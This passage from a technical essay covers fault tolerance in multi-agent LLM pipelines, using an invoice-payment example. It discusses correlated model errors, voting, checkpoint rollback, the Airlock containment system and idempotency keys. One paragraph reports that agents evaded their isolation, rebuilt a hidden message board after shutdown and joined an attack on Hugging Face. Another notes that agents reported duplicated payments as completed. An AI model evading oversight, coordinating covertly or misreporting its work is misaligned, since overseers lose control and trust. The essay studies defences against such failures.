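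The distinction between crashes and wrong answers matters most when too many agents fail. If three of five agents crash, the system can detect the missing answers and stop, but if three give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. Counting both failures as crashes hides the second, which is more dangerous.

### The claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel and colleagues calculate the error rate of a vote from the chance that at least half the answers are wrong. With five independent answers, each wrong 5 percent of the time, that chance is

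10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 1,160 errors per million actions. With 13 answers, the same formula gives about one error per million.

To save money, the system starts with five answers and collects up to 13 only if the vote is contested, which happened in about 11 percent of actions. The published rule accepts any answer with 60 percent of the votes, which is three out of five. If three agents give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without collecting the additional answers that might correct it. If wrong answers always matched, the error rate would therefore remain at 1,160 per million.

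Elsewhere, the paper calls a three-to-two split contested. Under that stricter rule, four or five matching wrong answers would still get through, at a rate of about 30 per million according to the formula. The system can reach 3.4 per million only if wrong answers seldom match, which Patel and colleagues assume.

They also assume that errors are independent, though they report a correlation of 0.08 between different model families. At that correlation, their formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of about 0.4 percent, or 4,000 per million.

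The results table lists 3.4 errors per million for the full system but not the number of actions that rate is based on. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher, a tester would have to check about 880,000 actions without finding an error. Voting probably reduced random mistakes in these tasks, but the table is weak evidence for such a precise rate. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot correct errors caused by a bias that all the agents share.

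The vote can go wrong even if the bias affects only some of the models. The tests used three models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. Suppose the system divides five readings of an invoice as evenly as possible, so that two models read it twice and the third reads it once. If any two of the models consistently misread "4.800,0 EUR" as 48,000, they cast at least three of the five votes, and the wrong amount wins. Taking 13 readings would not help, because those two models would then cast at least eight votes.

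## Why copies fail together and what diversity buys

How often replicas make the same mistake depends on the cause. A worn-out chip usually affects one computer at a time, but a bug in a program is in every copy, so running the same program on three computers gives no protection against the bug.

### N-version programming

In the late 1970s, software engineers proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, without talking to one another. The versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter adopts the majority output. Ideally, each mistake appears in only one version.

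Some safety-critical systems have run two versions of a program and compared their outputs. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways had two programs control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

Cost was the main obstacle to N-version programming, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap that people are again producing many versions from one specification.

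The expected benefit was large because two versions that each fail independently on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions need not be very good, and someone even suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

### 27 programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence appeared in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million simulated inputs. For every input, Knight and Leveson compared the version's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million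 tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

The programs were good, with six never failing and the average program failing on about 700 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. One fault was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student handled only one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the second program failed only when the first did too.

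Voting still helped, with groups of three programs failing on an average of 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average for groups would have been about one. Reliability also varied widely, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

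### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, lead author of the 2004 definitions of fault and error, was a leading advocate of N-version programming. He and three former students at UCLA repeatedly criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper.

The critics argued that a casual student project with only 200 acceptance tests was weak evidence about N-version programming done properly. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also done their own testing, and that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

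The critics also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. The published results did not include a test of independence, which concerns whether programs fail on the same inputs. Programs can fail together because of faults that look unrelated. The specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

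The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics. The team tested 20 programs from four universities and also had to reject the hypothesis that programs fail independently. All these experiments relied on students, so they are weaker evidence about professional teams. However, one participant in the 1986 experiment with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

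Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that matters more for agents than it did for the interceptor program. He argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar enough to form a majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no output has also failed. That is true of an aircraft that has to keep flying, but an invoice pipeline can hold a payment until someone looks at it, so two matching wrong amounts are much worse there than two different ones.

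### Why independent work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written in complete isolation can still fail together, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose a very large number of teams each write their own version of the program. The difficulty of an input *x* is measured by θ(*x*), the share of these programs that fail on it. Two of the programs are then picked at random.

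1. One program's chance of failing on a random input is the average difficulty, E[θ].
2. On one particular input *x*, the two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)².
3. Nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance that both fail is the average of this over all inputs, E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

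P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, which is the usual assumption. The variance is never negative, so the actual probability is at least this high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

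Replicas of a language model fit this description well, since each is a separate draw from the same process. Suppose 90 percent of invoices are easy and the Reader gets 2 percent of them wrong. The other 10 percent use unfamiliar number formats, and the Reader gets 82 percent of those wrong. The average error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10 percent. The chance that two replicas both fail on an invoice is the square of that average plus the variance in difficulty, which is 0.01 + 0.0576, or about 6.8 percent. If the replicas failed independently, it would be 1 percent.

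A majority vote barely helps. The table assumes that wrong readings of the same invoice match, as they would if every replica read "4.800,0" as 48,000.

| Replicas voting | Wrong on easy invoices | Wrong on hard invoices | Wrong overall | Wrong overall if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 91.4% | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 95.6% | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

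Voting removes nearly all the errors on easy invoices but adds errors on hard ones, because most replicas get those wrong. Five replicas therefore do slightly worse than three. Eckhardt and Lee also found such cases, and proved that voting helps on average as long as no input makes more than half of the versions fail.

Comparing two replicas and holding the payment when they disagree works better than a vote. Wrong payments fall from 10 to 6.8 percent, and a person has to review another 6.5 percent of invoices.

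Making the versions more reliable does not make their failures independent, because independence depends on how unevenly the failures are spread across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a version fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the uneven difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, 17 versions are needed.

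Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers can rarely measure how difficult an input is, because that would require many independently written programs. Measuring difficulty is much easier with a language model. The company could take several hundred invoices whose amounts it knows and run the Reader 20 times on each. If most of the errors come from a few invoices that the Reader nearly always gets wrong, more replicas will not help.

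### Making the versions differ on purpose

So far, any differences between versions have arisen by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered forced diversity, in which a manager requires the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function. For a version made with method A and another made with method B,

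P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose a different kind of Reader also has an average error rate of 10 percent, but handles foreign number formats well and has trouble with handwritten corrections. If no invoice is hard for both Readers, 80 percent are easy for both and 20 percent are hard for one. With error rates of 2 percent on easy invoices and 82 percent on hard ones, both Readers fail on 0.36 percent of invoices (0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.82). That is about a third of the rate for independent Readers and about a nineteenth of the rate for two replicas of the original.

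A pair whose failures are negatively correlated is hard to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment, and a negative one only in a more contrived experiment. A very different partner may also be unreliable, in which case a pair built with the best method could be more reliable than a mixed pair.

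Forced diversity can make a vote of three less accurate. Suppose there are three unusual invoice formats, each used by 5 percent of suppliers. Reader A misreads formats 1 and 2, Reader B misreads 2 and 3, and Reader C misreads 1 and 3, so each is wrong on 10 percent of invoices. But two of the three readers are wrong on every invoice in an unusual format. If their wrong amounts match, the vote is wrong on 15 percent of invoices, compared with 10 percent for three copies of Reader A.

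### How often language models make the same mistake

Researchers measure shared errors in language models in two ways. Error correlation measures whether models fail on the same questions. Agreement on errors measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which allows a mistake to win a vote.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models agree on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate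 models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Those models are now old, but newer work has found a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the correct answer was nearly always among the responses but often lost the vote.

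Related models can also outvote a correct answer when they share an error. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from one family. On some questions, that family's shared errors outvoted the best model's correct answer. A designer whose Readers process scanned invoices should therefore count both the replicas and the model families that support an amount.

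In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Voting cannot solve those problems, because no model proposed the right answer. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent, so a designer who measures only pairs will underestimate how often a large group fails completely. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate of complete failure could plausibly lie between 3 and 8 percent. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers.

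The same problem affects judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, where the correct choice was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges,

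*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. The three judges therefore count as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8. The formula describes how much statistical evidence the votes contain, and does not predict how accurate a majority will be.

### When the judge shares the worker's mistakes

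A judge is useful only if it recognizes the errors of the model it judges. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others, so any mistake a model shared with the judge was marked correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same provider. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers sometimes contradicted the judge's wrong ones. Judges in agent pipelines usually see the answer they are grading and may have other evidence, but the judges in this test had neither.

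The earlier example shows how much this can reduce a check's coverage. Suppose a second model rereads every invoice and approves the Reader's amount if it gets the same one. If it finds the same invoices difficult, each model will be right on 90 percent of all invoices, but both will make the same mistake on 6.8 percent, so the second model will catch only 32 percent of the Reader's errors.

### What each kind of difference buys

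The table compares the error correlation after a change with a suitable baseline. The tasks and models differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| What differs | Correlation of errors | Baseline | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, with more randomness | 0.18 | 0.42 for the same model without it | Patel and colleagues |
| Random seed in training | 0.36–0.39 | 0.24 between different models | Hossain and colleagues |
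| Model family | 0.46 | 0.53 within a family | Chen |
| Provider, for leading models | 0.42 | 0.40 within one provider | Hossain and colleagues |
| Capability, leading and small models | 0.07 | 0.44 among leading models, 0.20 among small ones | Hossain and colleagues |

**Another sample** is the cheapest change, but it removes only slips that vary from run to run.

**Changing the prompt** gave no consistent benefit. In Hossain and colleagues' main group of ten small judges, those with different prompt styles shared as many errors as those with the same style. A new prompt should help more when the old one caused the error, for example by not mentioning number formats.

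**Another model or provider** helps less than the brand names suggest. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found a correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Patel and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.08 between model families, but this is far below the other measurements. A second provider still protects against outages and unannounced updates.

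Mixing strong and weak models produced the most independent errors, partly because weak models make so many mistakes of their own. This independence adds little accuracy if the extra votes are often wrong. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 percent.

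**Another source of evidence** addresses errors that changing models cannot fix. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models decided how bets on real events had turned out. Each was right about 82 percent of the time, so their majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time if their errors were independent. The actual vote was less accurate, typically because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading for all three. Similarly, if a supplier prints the wrong total on an invoice, every Reader that reads it correctly will report the wrong amount. The purchase order can reveal the mistake because it doesn't come from the supplier.

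**A check that uses no model**, such as the code that compares the amount with the purchase order, is unaffected by foreign number formats because it never reads the invoice. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the invoices that are hard for the Reader are no harder than others for the code.

The code can still make mistakes, and some may occur on the same invoices that the Reader gets wrong. Littlewood and colleagues caution that even when subsystems are built on different principles, treating their failures as independent requires evidence. For example, if purchase orders list prices without tax and the Reader mistakenly copies the pre-tax amount from the invoice, the two figures match and the code approves the wrong amount. The code also depends on the Reader if it uses the order number the Reader extracted, so it is safer for the code to look up the supplier's open orders in the company's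 own records.

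## Stopping the spread after an alarm and recovering

Some errors get past every check and vote. Suppose a clerk notices the incorrect 48,000 euros half an hour after the Reader wrote it. By then the Matcher and the Approver have read the figure, and other agents may have used their findings. The company has to stop every action that still depends on the wrong amount and restore the pipeline to a state without it.

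Switching everything off may not stop the spread. The agents that got around their isolation at OpenAI in July 2026 had used a shared software repository as a message board. Zhan and colleagues recount that within two days after the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of those agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

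### Checkpoints and the domino effect

The classical way to recover a program is rollback. The program regularly saves its state to storage that survives a crash, and after a failure it restarts from one of these saved states, called checkpoints. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) explains why this is harder when programs exchange messages. If a sender rolls back to before it sent a message, the receiver must roll back to before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver's state includes a message that the restored sender has not yet sent.

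One rollback can therefore force another. Suppose the Reader and the Matcher both start at 9:00 and save their states independently. The Reader saves at 9:20 and 9:40, and the Matcher saves at 9:10 and 9:30. The Reader sends amounts to the Matcher at 9:05, 9:25 and 9:45, and the Matcher sends questions back at 9:15 and 9:35. The Reader crashes at 9:50.

| Who goes back | To the state saved at | Message this cancels |
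|---|---|---|
| Reader | 9:40 | The amount sent at 9:45 |
| Matcher | 9:30 | The question sent at 9:35 |
| Reader | 9:20 | The amount sent at 9:25 |
| Matcher | 9:10 | The question sent at 9:15 |
| Reader | 9:00, the start | The amount sent at 9:05 |
| Matcher | 9:00, the start | None |

Both agents lose all their work to the domino effect, despite having four checkpoints between them. Randell and Xu (2025) note in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that the 1975 paper on recovery blocks introduced both the domino effect and a remedy called a conversation. Processes in a conversation save their states when they enter, exchange messages only with one another, and leave together once all have passed their acceptance tests.

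Processes can also coordinate their checkpoints so that the saved states are consistent with each other. The most recent consistent set is the recovery line. If the Reader and the Matcher had both saved their states at 9:40, the crash would have cancelled only the 9:45 amount, and both would have restarted from 9:40. The invoice pipeline's orchestrator runs one agent at a time, so it can easily coordinate checkpoints by saving the shared record and every agent's context between two invoices.

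The protocols in the survey assume that a failed process stops, so its last checkpoint is sound. But an agent that misreads an invoice keeps running and saves the error in its checkpoints. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. Any checkpoint from that gap may restore the error, so the designer has to find out when the error entered.

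### Effects outside the system

Rollback also cannot undo effects outside the system. Elnozahy and colleagues note that a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot take back its banknotes. Before a system releases such an output, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which the output is sent. The harness should therefore save a payment request before sending it to the bank, because otherwise a restored pipeline has no record that it may already have paid.

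If the payment was wrong, the company can only compensate for it, for example by asking the supplier for a refund. A saga is a long task in which each step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Some effects have no adequate compensation, such as the disclosure of a confidential price in an email.

### Containment domains

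It is cheaper to catch an error before anything leaves the region. Sullivan, Yoon and Erez (2011), in *Containment Domains*, proposed a way to build this into programs for very large computers. The programmer divides the program into domains, each with four parts:

1. **Preserve.** The domain saves the state it would need to start again.
2. **Body.** It does the work.
3. **Detect.** It checks the results before any of them leave the domain.
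4. **Recover.** If the check fails, it restores the saved state and usually runs the body again.

This resembles a recovery block, but domains also nest, and an inner domain can pass an error it cannot handle to the domain around it. Sullivan and colleagues pass errors outward in this way to handle permanent faults. Running the calculation again is enough if a cosmic ray flips a bit, but a stuck circuit will produce the same error each time, so the system has to switch to another unit or pass the problem up.

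The Reader's misreading of "4.800,0 EUR" is more like the stuck circuit. An inner domain could cover one invoice, and ordinary code could compare the amount with the purchase order before the Approver sees it. If the comparison fails, the harness deletes what the agents wrote and retries once in a fresh context. If it fails again, the outer domain, which covers the day's invoices, switches to a different model or asks a person. The domain needn't save everything, since the harness can fetch the invoice again from the original file.

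A domain still releases whatever its check misses. After that, recovery depends on knowing who has used the wrong result.

### How Airlock traces contamination

Zhan and colleagues designed Airlock to contain errors that other agents have already read. Its agents form a tree in which each parent delegates tasks to its children. The rule that a parent can pass on only permissions it already has takes this form:

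Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent).

Grant(child) is what the administrator allows that agent to do, so a child needs each permission from both the administrator and its parent.

Data can cross between branches of the tree, because agents in different branches can read the same record. A program on each computer therefore logs every read, write and external action, and a central coordinator combines the logs into a provenance graph. An arrow *u* → *v* means *u* influenced *v*. Arrows also connect successive turns of an agent that keeps a conversation or a memory. If an agent does not declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats everything the agent received as used.

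An alarm identifies a set *X*₀ of faulty outputs or agent runs. Airlock then applies this rule:

taint(*v*) ⇔ *v* ∈ *X*₀, or some *u* → *v* has taint(*u*) and *t*_taint(*u*) ≤ *t*_use(*u* → *v*).

Something is contaminated if the alarm named it or if it used something already contaminated. If an Auditor read the shared record at 10:00 and the Reader added the 48,000 at 10:05, the Auditor stays clean. The rule is cautious, because a Matcher that read the 48,000 and rejected it still counts as contaminated. Contamination also passes from one turn of a conversation to the next, so if the Matcher handles all the day's invoices in one context, one bad amount contaminates every invoice after it.

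### Freezing everything or finding the cheapest cut

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. It pauses every contaminated agent, blocks its output, and holds contaminated items and pending actions.

The alternative, called the optimized cut, lets more work continue. The coordinator draws a graph of the work in progress and what each agent could do next, then looks for the cheapest set *C* of switches that separates the contaminated agents from the protected actions, such as payments:

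minimize Σ *c*(*a*) over the switches *a* in *C*, such that no path remains from a contaminated agent to a protected action.

The cost *c*(*a*) estimates how much healthy work the switch *a* would stop. Suppose the Reader and the Matcher are contaminated and can reach the bank only through the Approver. If pausing an agent has a cost of 2 and withdrawing the Approver's permission to pay has a cost of 0.5, the minimum-cost cut is to withdraw the permission. The agents keep running, and any contaminated work that doesn't lead to a protected action also continues.

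A switch also has to work in time. Airlock counts one only if

now + 0.05 s + *L* < *d*,

where *L* is the time allowed for the command to take effect, 0.4 seconds by default, and *d* is the earliest moment the action could happen.

In general this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The difficulty arises when one switch cuts links at several agents. Airlock's switches usually nest, because pausing an agent blocks everything that withdrawing one of its permissions would. Zhan and colleagues prove that when switches nest, a single run of a standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the best cut.

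Because the agents keep working while the coordinator calculates, Airlock starts with a cut and temporary holds on output from every agent the contamination could still reach. It releases the holds it doesn't need only after each computer has confirmed the commands and the coordinator has read that computer's log up to the confirmation. Under the system's assumptions, no contaminated protected action can go through after that point, though one that finishes sooner can still do harm. In the main tests, that point came a median of 0.18 seconds after the alarm.

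### The smart-home test

In one test, a planner gave a household assistant a schedule with a wrong entry. The assistant answered questions and sometimes switched a lamp, while a separate automation agent operated two other devices without reading the schedule. The late alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, by which time it had typically sent seven bad lamp commands. The table shows what happened after the alarm, averaged over five runs.

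| Response to the late alarm | Bad lamp commands | Answers based on the wrong schedule | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output changed nothing, because the schedule was already in the assistant's memory. Stopping the planner's team worked as well as full quarantine, but only because that team included the assistant and not the automation agent. In 54 runs of other workflows, stopping the team prevented every bad action in only 15. Both versions of Airlock did so in all 54, with full quarantine keeping a median of 83 percent of the healthy work and the optimized cut keeping all of it.

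No response to the late alarm produced a correct answer, since Airlock does not repair contaminated memory. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, rejecting the planner's output, worked best. It kept all 45 answers correct, while Airlock averaged nine correct answers because its hold arrived before the assistant's first read in only one of five runs.

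Those agents were scripted programs, but Zhan and colleagues also ran six combinations of language models that prepared real meeting rooms from a shared calendar. In every run with a corrupted calendar entry, the model that read the entry accepted it. With Airlock, no wrong lamp command or announcement followed the alarm. When the corruption began at the main planner, the assistant answered none of the six user questions under full quarantine, but answered five correctly under the optimized cut.

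### What Airlock takes for granted

Airlock needs an alarm that identifies the true source of an error, and getting one may be the hardest part for semantic errors. In most of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, nothing flagged a problem. An alarm may also point to a symptom rather than its source. In 36 runs where this happened, tracing backwards always ranked the symptom first and the true source second. Containment that started from the symptom missed other branches, and in one workflow it failed in all nine runs.

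All traffic must also pass through the logging programs, because the graph contains no arrow between two agents that communicate through an unlogged channel. The coordinator, the logging programs and the gateway to external devices must be trustworthy, although they may crash or respond slowly. The agents must not be trying to evade control. In a test with 63 agents, the single coordinator fell up to 90 seconds behind on its logs, and only one of 22 runs avoided every bad action after the alarm.

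### Why a restarted agent may pay twice

Once the spread has stopped, the company will want to rerun the interrupted work. Classical recovery can replay a program exactly by logging every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, but a language model may write a different request the second time.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make it repeat a payment, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *ACRFence*. Banks can detect a repeated transfer by its reference number. In the experiment, the agent made a transfer, crashed, and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It then generated a new reference number, so the simulated bank paid again. This happened in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. *ACRFence* proposes recording every irreversible action and comparing new requests with the record. A request with the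 same intent would get the old result back, and one with a different intent would need an explicit decision to start a new branch. The proposal has not been implemented, and the comparison would itself rely on a language model.

An agent can also repeat an action without any rollback. If a payment request times out, the bank may never have received it, or the bank may have paid and the confirmation was lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on this problem in 25,930 simulated runs. Leading models instructed to act exactly once duplicated only 0.5 percent of actions whose confirmation was lost, because they checked before trying again. They duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs when the first request was still on its way, and in 74 percent when the network delivered one request twice. In the latter case, the agent received no error that could have prompted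 a check.

Better reasoning cannot prevent duplicate payments when a request is delayed. An agent that checks and finds no payment must eventually resend the request, or it will never finish the job if the first request was lost. But until a delayed request arrives, the agent cannot tell it from a lost one. Waiting before resending helps if the maximum delay is short and known. With delays of up to two hours, waiting one hour still left duplicates in 16 percent of runs.

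A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if the agent sends it again. When every service accepted such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". The harness should therefore create the key itself, perhaps from the supplier and invoice number, and reuse it after any restart. Duplicates are easy to miss without this protection, because agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs that contained a duplicate.

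Automatic retries by the harness are riskier than letting a strong model decide. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) had software resend a call up to three times when its confirmation was lost. This duplicated actions in 53 percent of trials with two small open models. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, it did so in 66 and 51 percent of trials, respectively. When every service accepted keys, the newer models produced no duplicates and recovered in 97 percent of trials on tasks they could complete when no fault occurred.

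Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. The next table shows the share of trials that recovered on four multi-step tasks, using the same two newer models. It again counts only trials where the task succeeded without a fault.

| When the fault occurred | Resend automatically | Check first, then resend |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
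| After the change, with the confirmation lost | 43% | 75% |

The system had to be able to repair most half-finished changes, as well as check them. In one task, an interrupted operation had left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt.

### When the checkpoint contains the fault

There is still little research on rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, they attributed the failure to a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again.

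The Reader has the same problem, because restoring it to its state before it opened the invoice leaves its model and instructions unchanged. Something has to change before the restart, such as the model or the instructions on number formats.

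## A worked design and how to test it

Restarting the Reader does not correct its misreadings, so the invoice pipeline has to tolerate them from the start. A complete design combines isolation, boundary checks and recovery. The rates here are illustrative, and a company would have to replace them with measurements from its own invoices.

### The fault hypothesis

Suppose the company processes 10,000 invoices. Of these, 8,000 have a purchase order and 2,000, such as bills for electricity and emergency repairs, have none. The fault hypothesis lists four faults.

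| Fault | What it can affect | Assumed frequency | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads an amount | Every agent that reads invoices with that model | 200 invoices | Comparison with the order or a second reading | A clerk corrects the record |
| An agent's process crashes | That process | 100 invoices | No answer within 60 seconds | Restart from the checkpoint before the invoice |
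| The bank's confirmation gets lost | The payment tool | 20 payments | Timeout | Resend with the same idempotency key |
| An invoice hides an instruction | Every agent that reads the invoice's text | 10 invoices | None assumed | None needed if those agents cannot pay |

A misreading may produce any well-formed amount. The hypothesis assumes at most one fault per invoice. It excludes bugs in the harness, wrong purchase orders and stolen bank credentials, so the company needs other safeguards against those.

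### Regions and checks

An invoice passes through five components:

1. **Reader.** It receives one invoice in a fresh context and returns typed fields, including the amount in cents. It can call no tools.
2. **Order check.** Ordinary code replaces the Matcher. It finds the supplier's open orders in the company's records and holds the invoice if the amount differs from the order by more than 5 percent.
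3. **Second model.** If the invoice has no order, a model from another provider reads the original document. Code holds the invoice if the two amounts differ.
4. **Approver.** It receives the typed fields and answers only "pay" or "hold", so it cannot change the amount.
5. **Payment gate.** This small program alone holds the bank credential. It takes the account number from the supplier list, repeats the comparison on the exact amount it is about to send, and creates the idempotency key.

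A payment may be impossible to reverse, so the last check belongs in the gate. The gate should run separately from the orchestrator and have its own access to the order records.

Each component is its own fault containment region for crashes. For misreadings, the regions of the Reader and the second model overlap, and the calculation assumes that the two share half of their errors.

### 10,000 invoices, three versions

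In the first version, which has no regions, the Reader, Matcher and Approver share one long conversation and can all call the payment tool. In the second, which has only isolation, each agent gets a fresh context for every invoice, only the Approver can request payments, and account numbers come from the supplier list. The third version is the full design.

The calculation uses these assumptions:

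- The Reader misreads 2 percent of amounts, whether or not the invoice has an order. In the shared conversation, earlier errors raise the total by a fifth.
- The Matcher catches half of the wrong amounts on invoices with orders and none on the rest. It also holds 1 percent of the correct invoices that have orders.
- The order check catches 95 percent of wrong amounts. It holds 2.5 percent of correct invoices.
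- The second model catches half of the wrong amounts and holds about 1 percent of correct invoices.
- Without an idempotency key, half of the lost confirmations lead to a second payment.
- One hidden instruction in ten succeeds if the agent reading it can pay.
- A clerk resolves every held invoice correctly, which is optimistic.

| | No regions | Isolation only | Isolation and independent checks |
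|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amounts from the Reader | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong amounts caught | 96 | 80 | 172 |
| Wrong amounts paid | 144 | 120 | 28 |
| Invoices paid twice | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Payments to a fraudster | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct invoices held | 78 | 78 | 216 |

Isolation stops errors from passing between invoices and keeps the fraudster from being paid, but the Reader's own mistakes still get through. Adding the independent checks and the key reduces bad payments from 130 to 28. The clerk then has to examine 388 invoices instead of 158, which at five minutes each adds about 19 hours of work, or 11 minutes for each bad payment prevented.

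The order lookup costs almost nothing and catches 152 of the wrong amounts. The second model catches 20 in 2,000 calls, which is still cheap if a call costs a few cents. Running it on the other 8,000 invoices would catch about four of the eight errors that the lookup missed, but it would also hold about 80 more correct invoices, or 20 for each error caught. The company should therefore use the second model only for invoices without orders.

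Those invoices account for 20 of the 28 wrong payments. If the clerk also confirmed every payment above 2,000 euros that had no order, none of these 20 could exceed that amount.

### The assumption that matters most

With *p* as the Reader's error rate, *c*₁ as the coverage of the order check and *c*₂ as that of the second model, the number of wrong amounts paid is

10,000 × *p* × [0.8(1 − *c*₁) + 0.2(1 − *c*₂)].

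The next table makes one assumption worse at a time.

| Assumption | Original value | Worse value | Wrong amounts paid |
|---|---|---|---|
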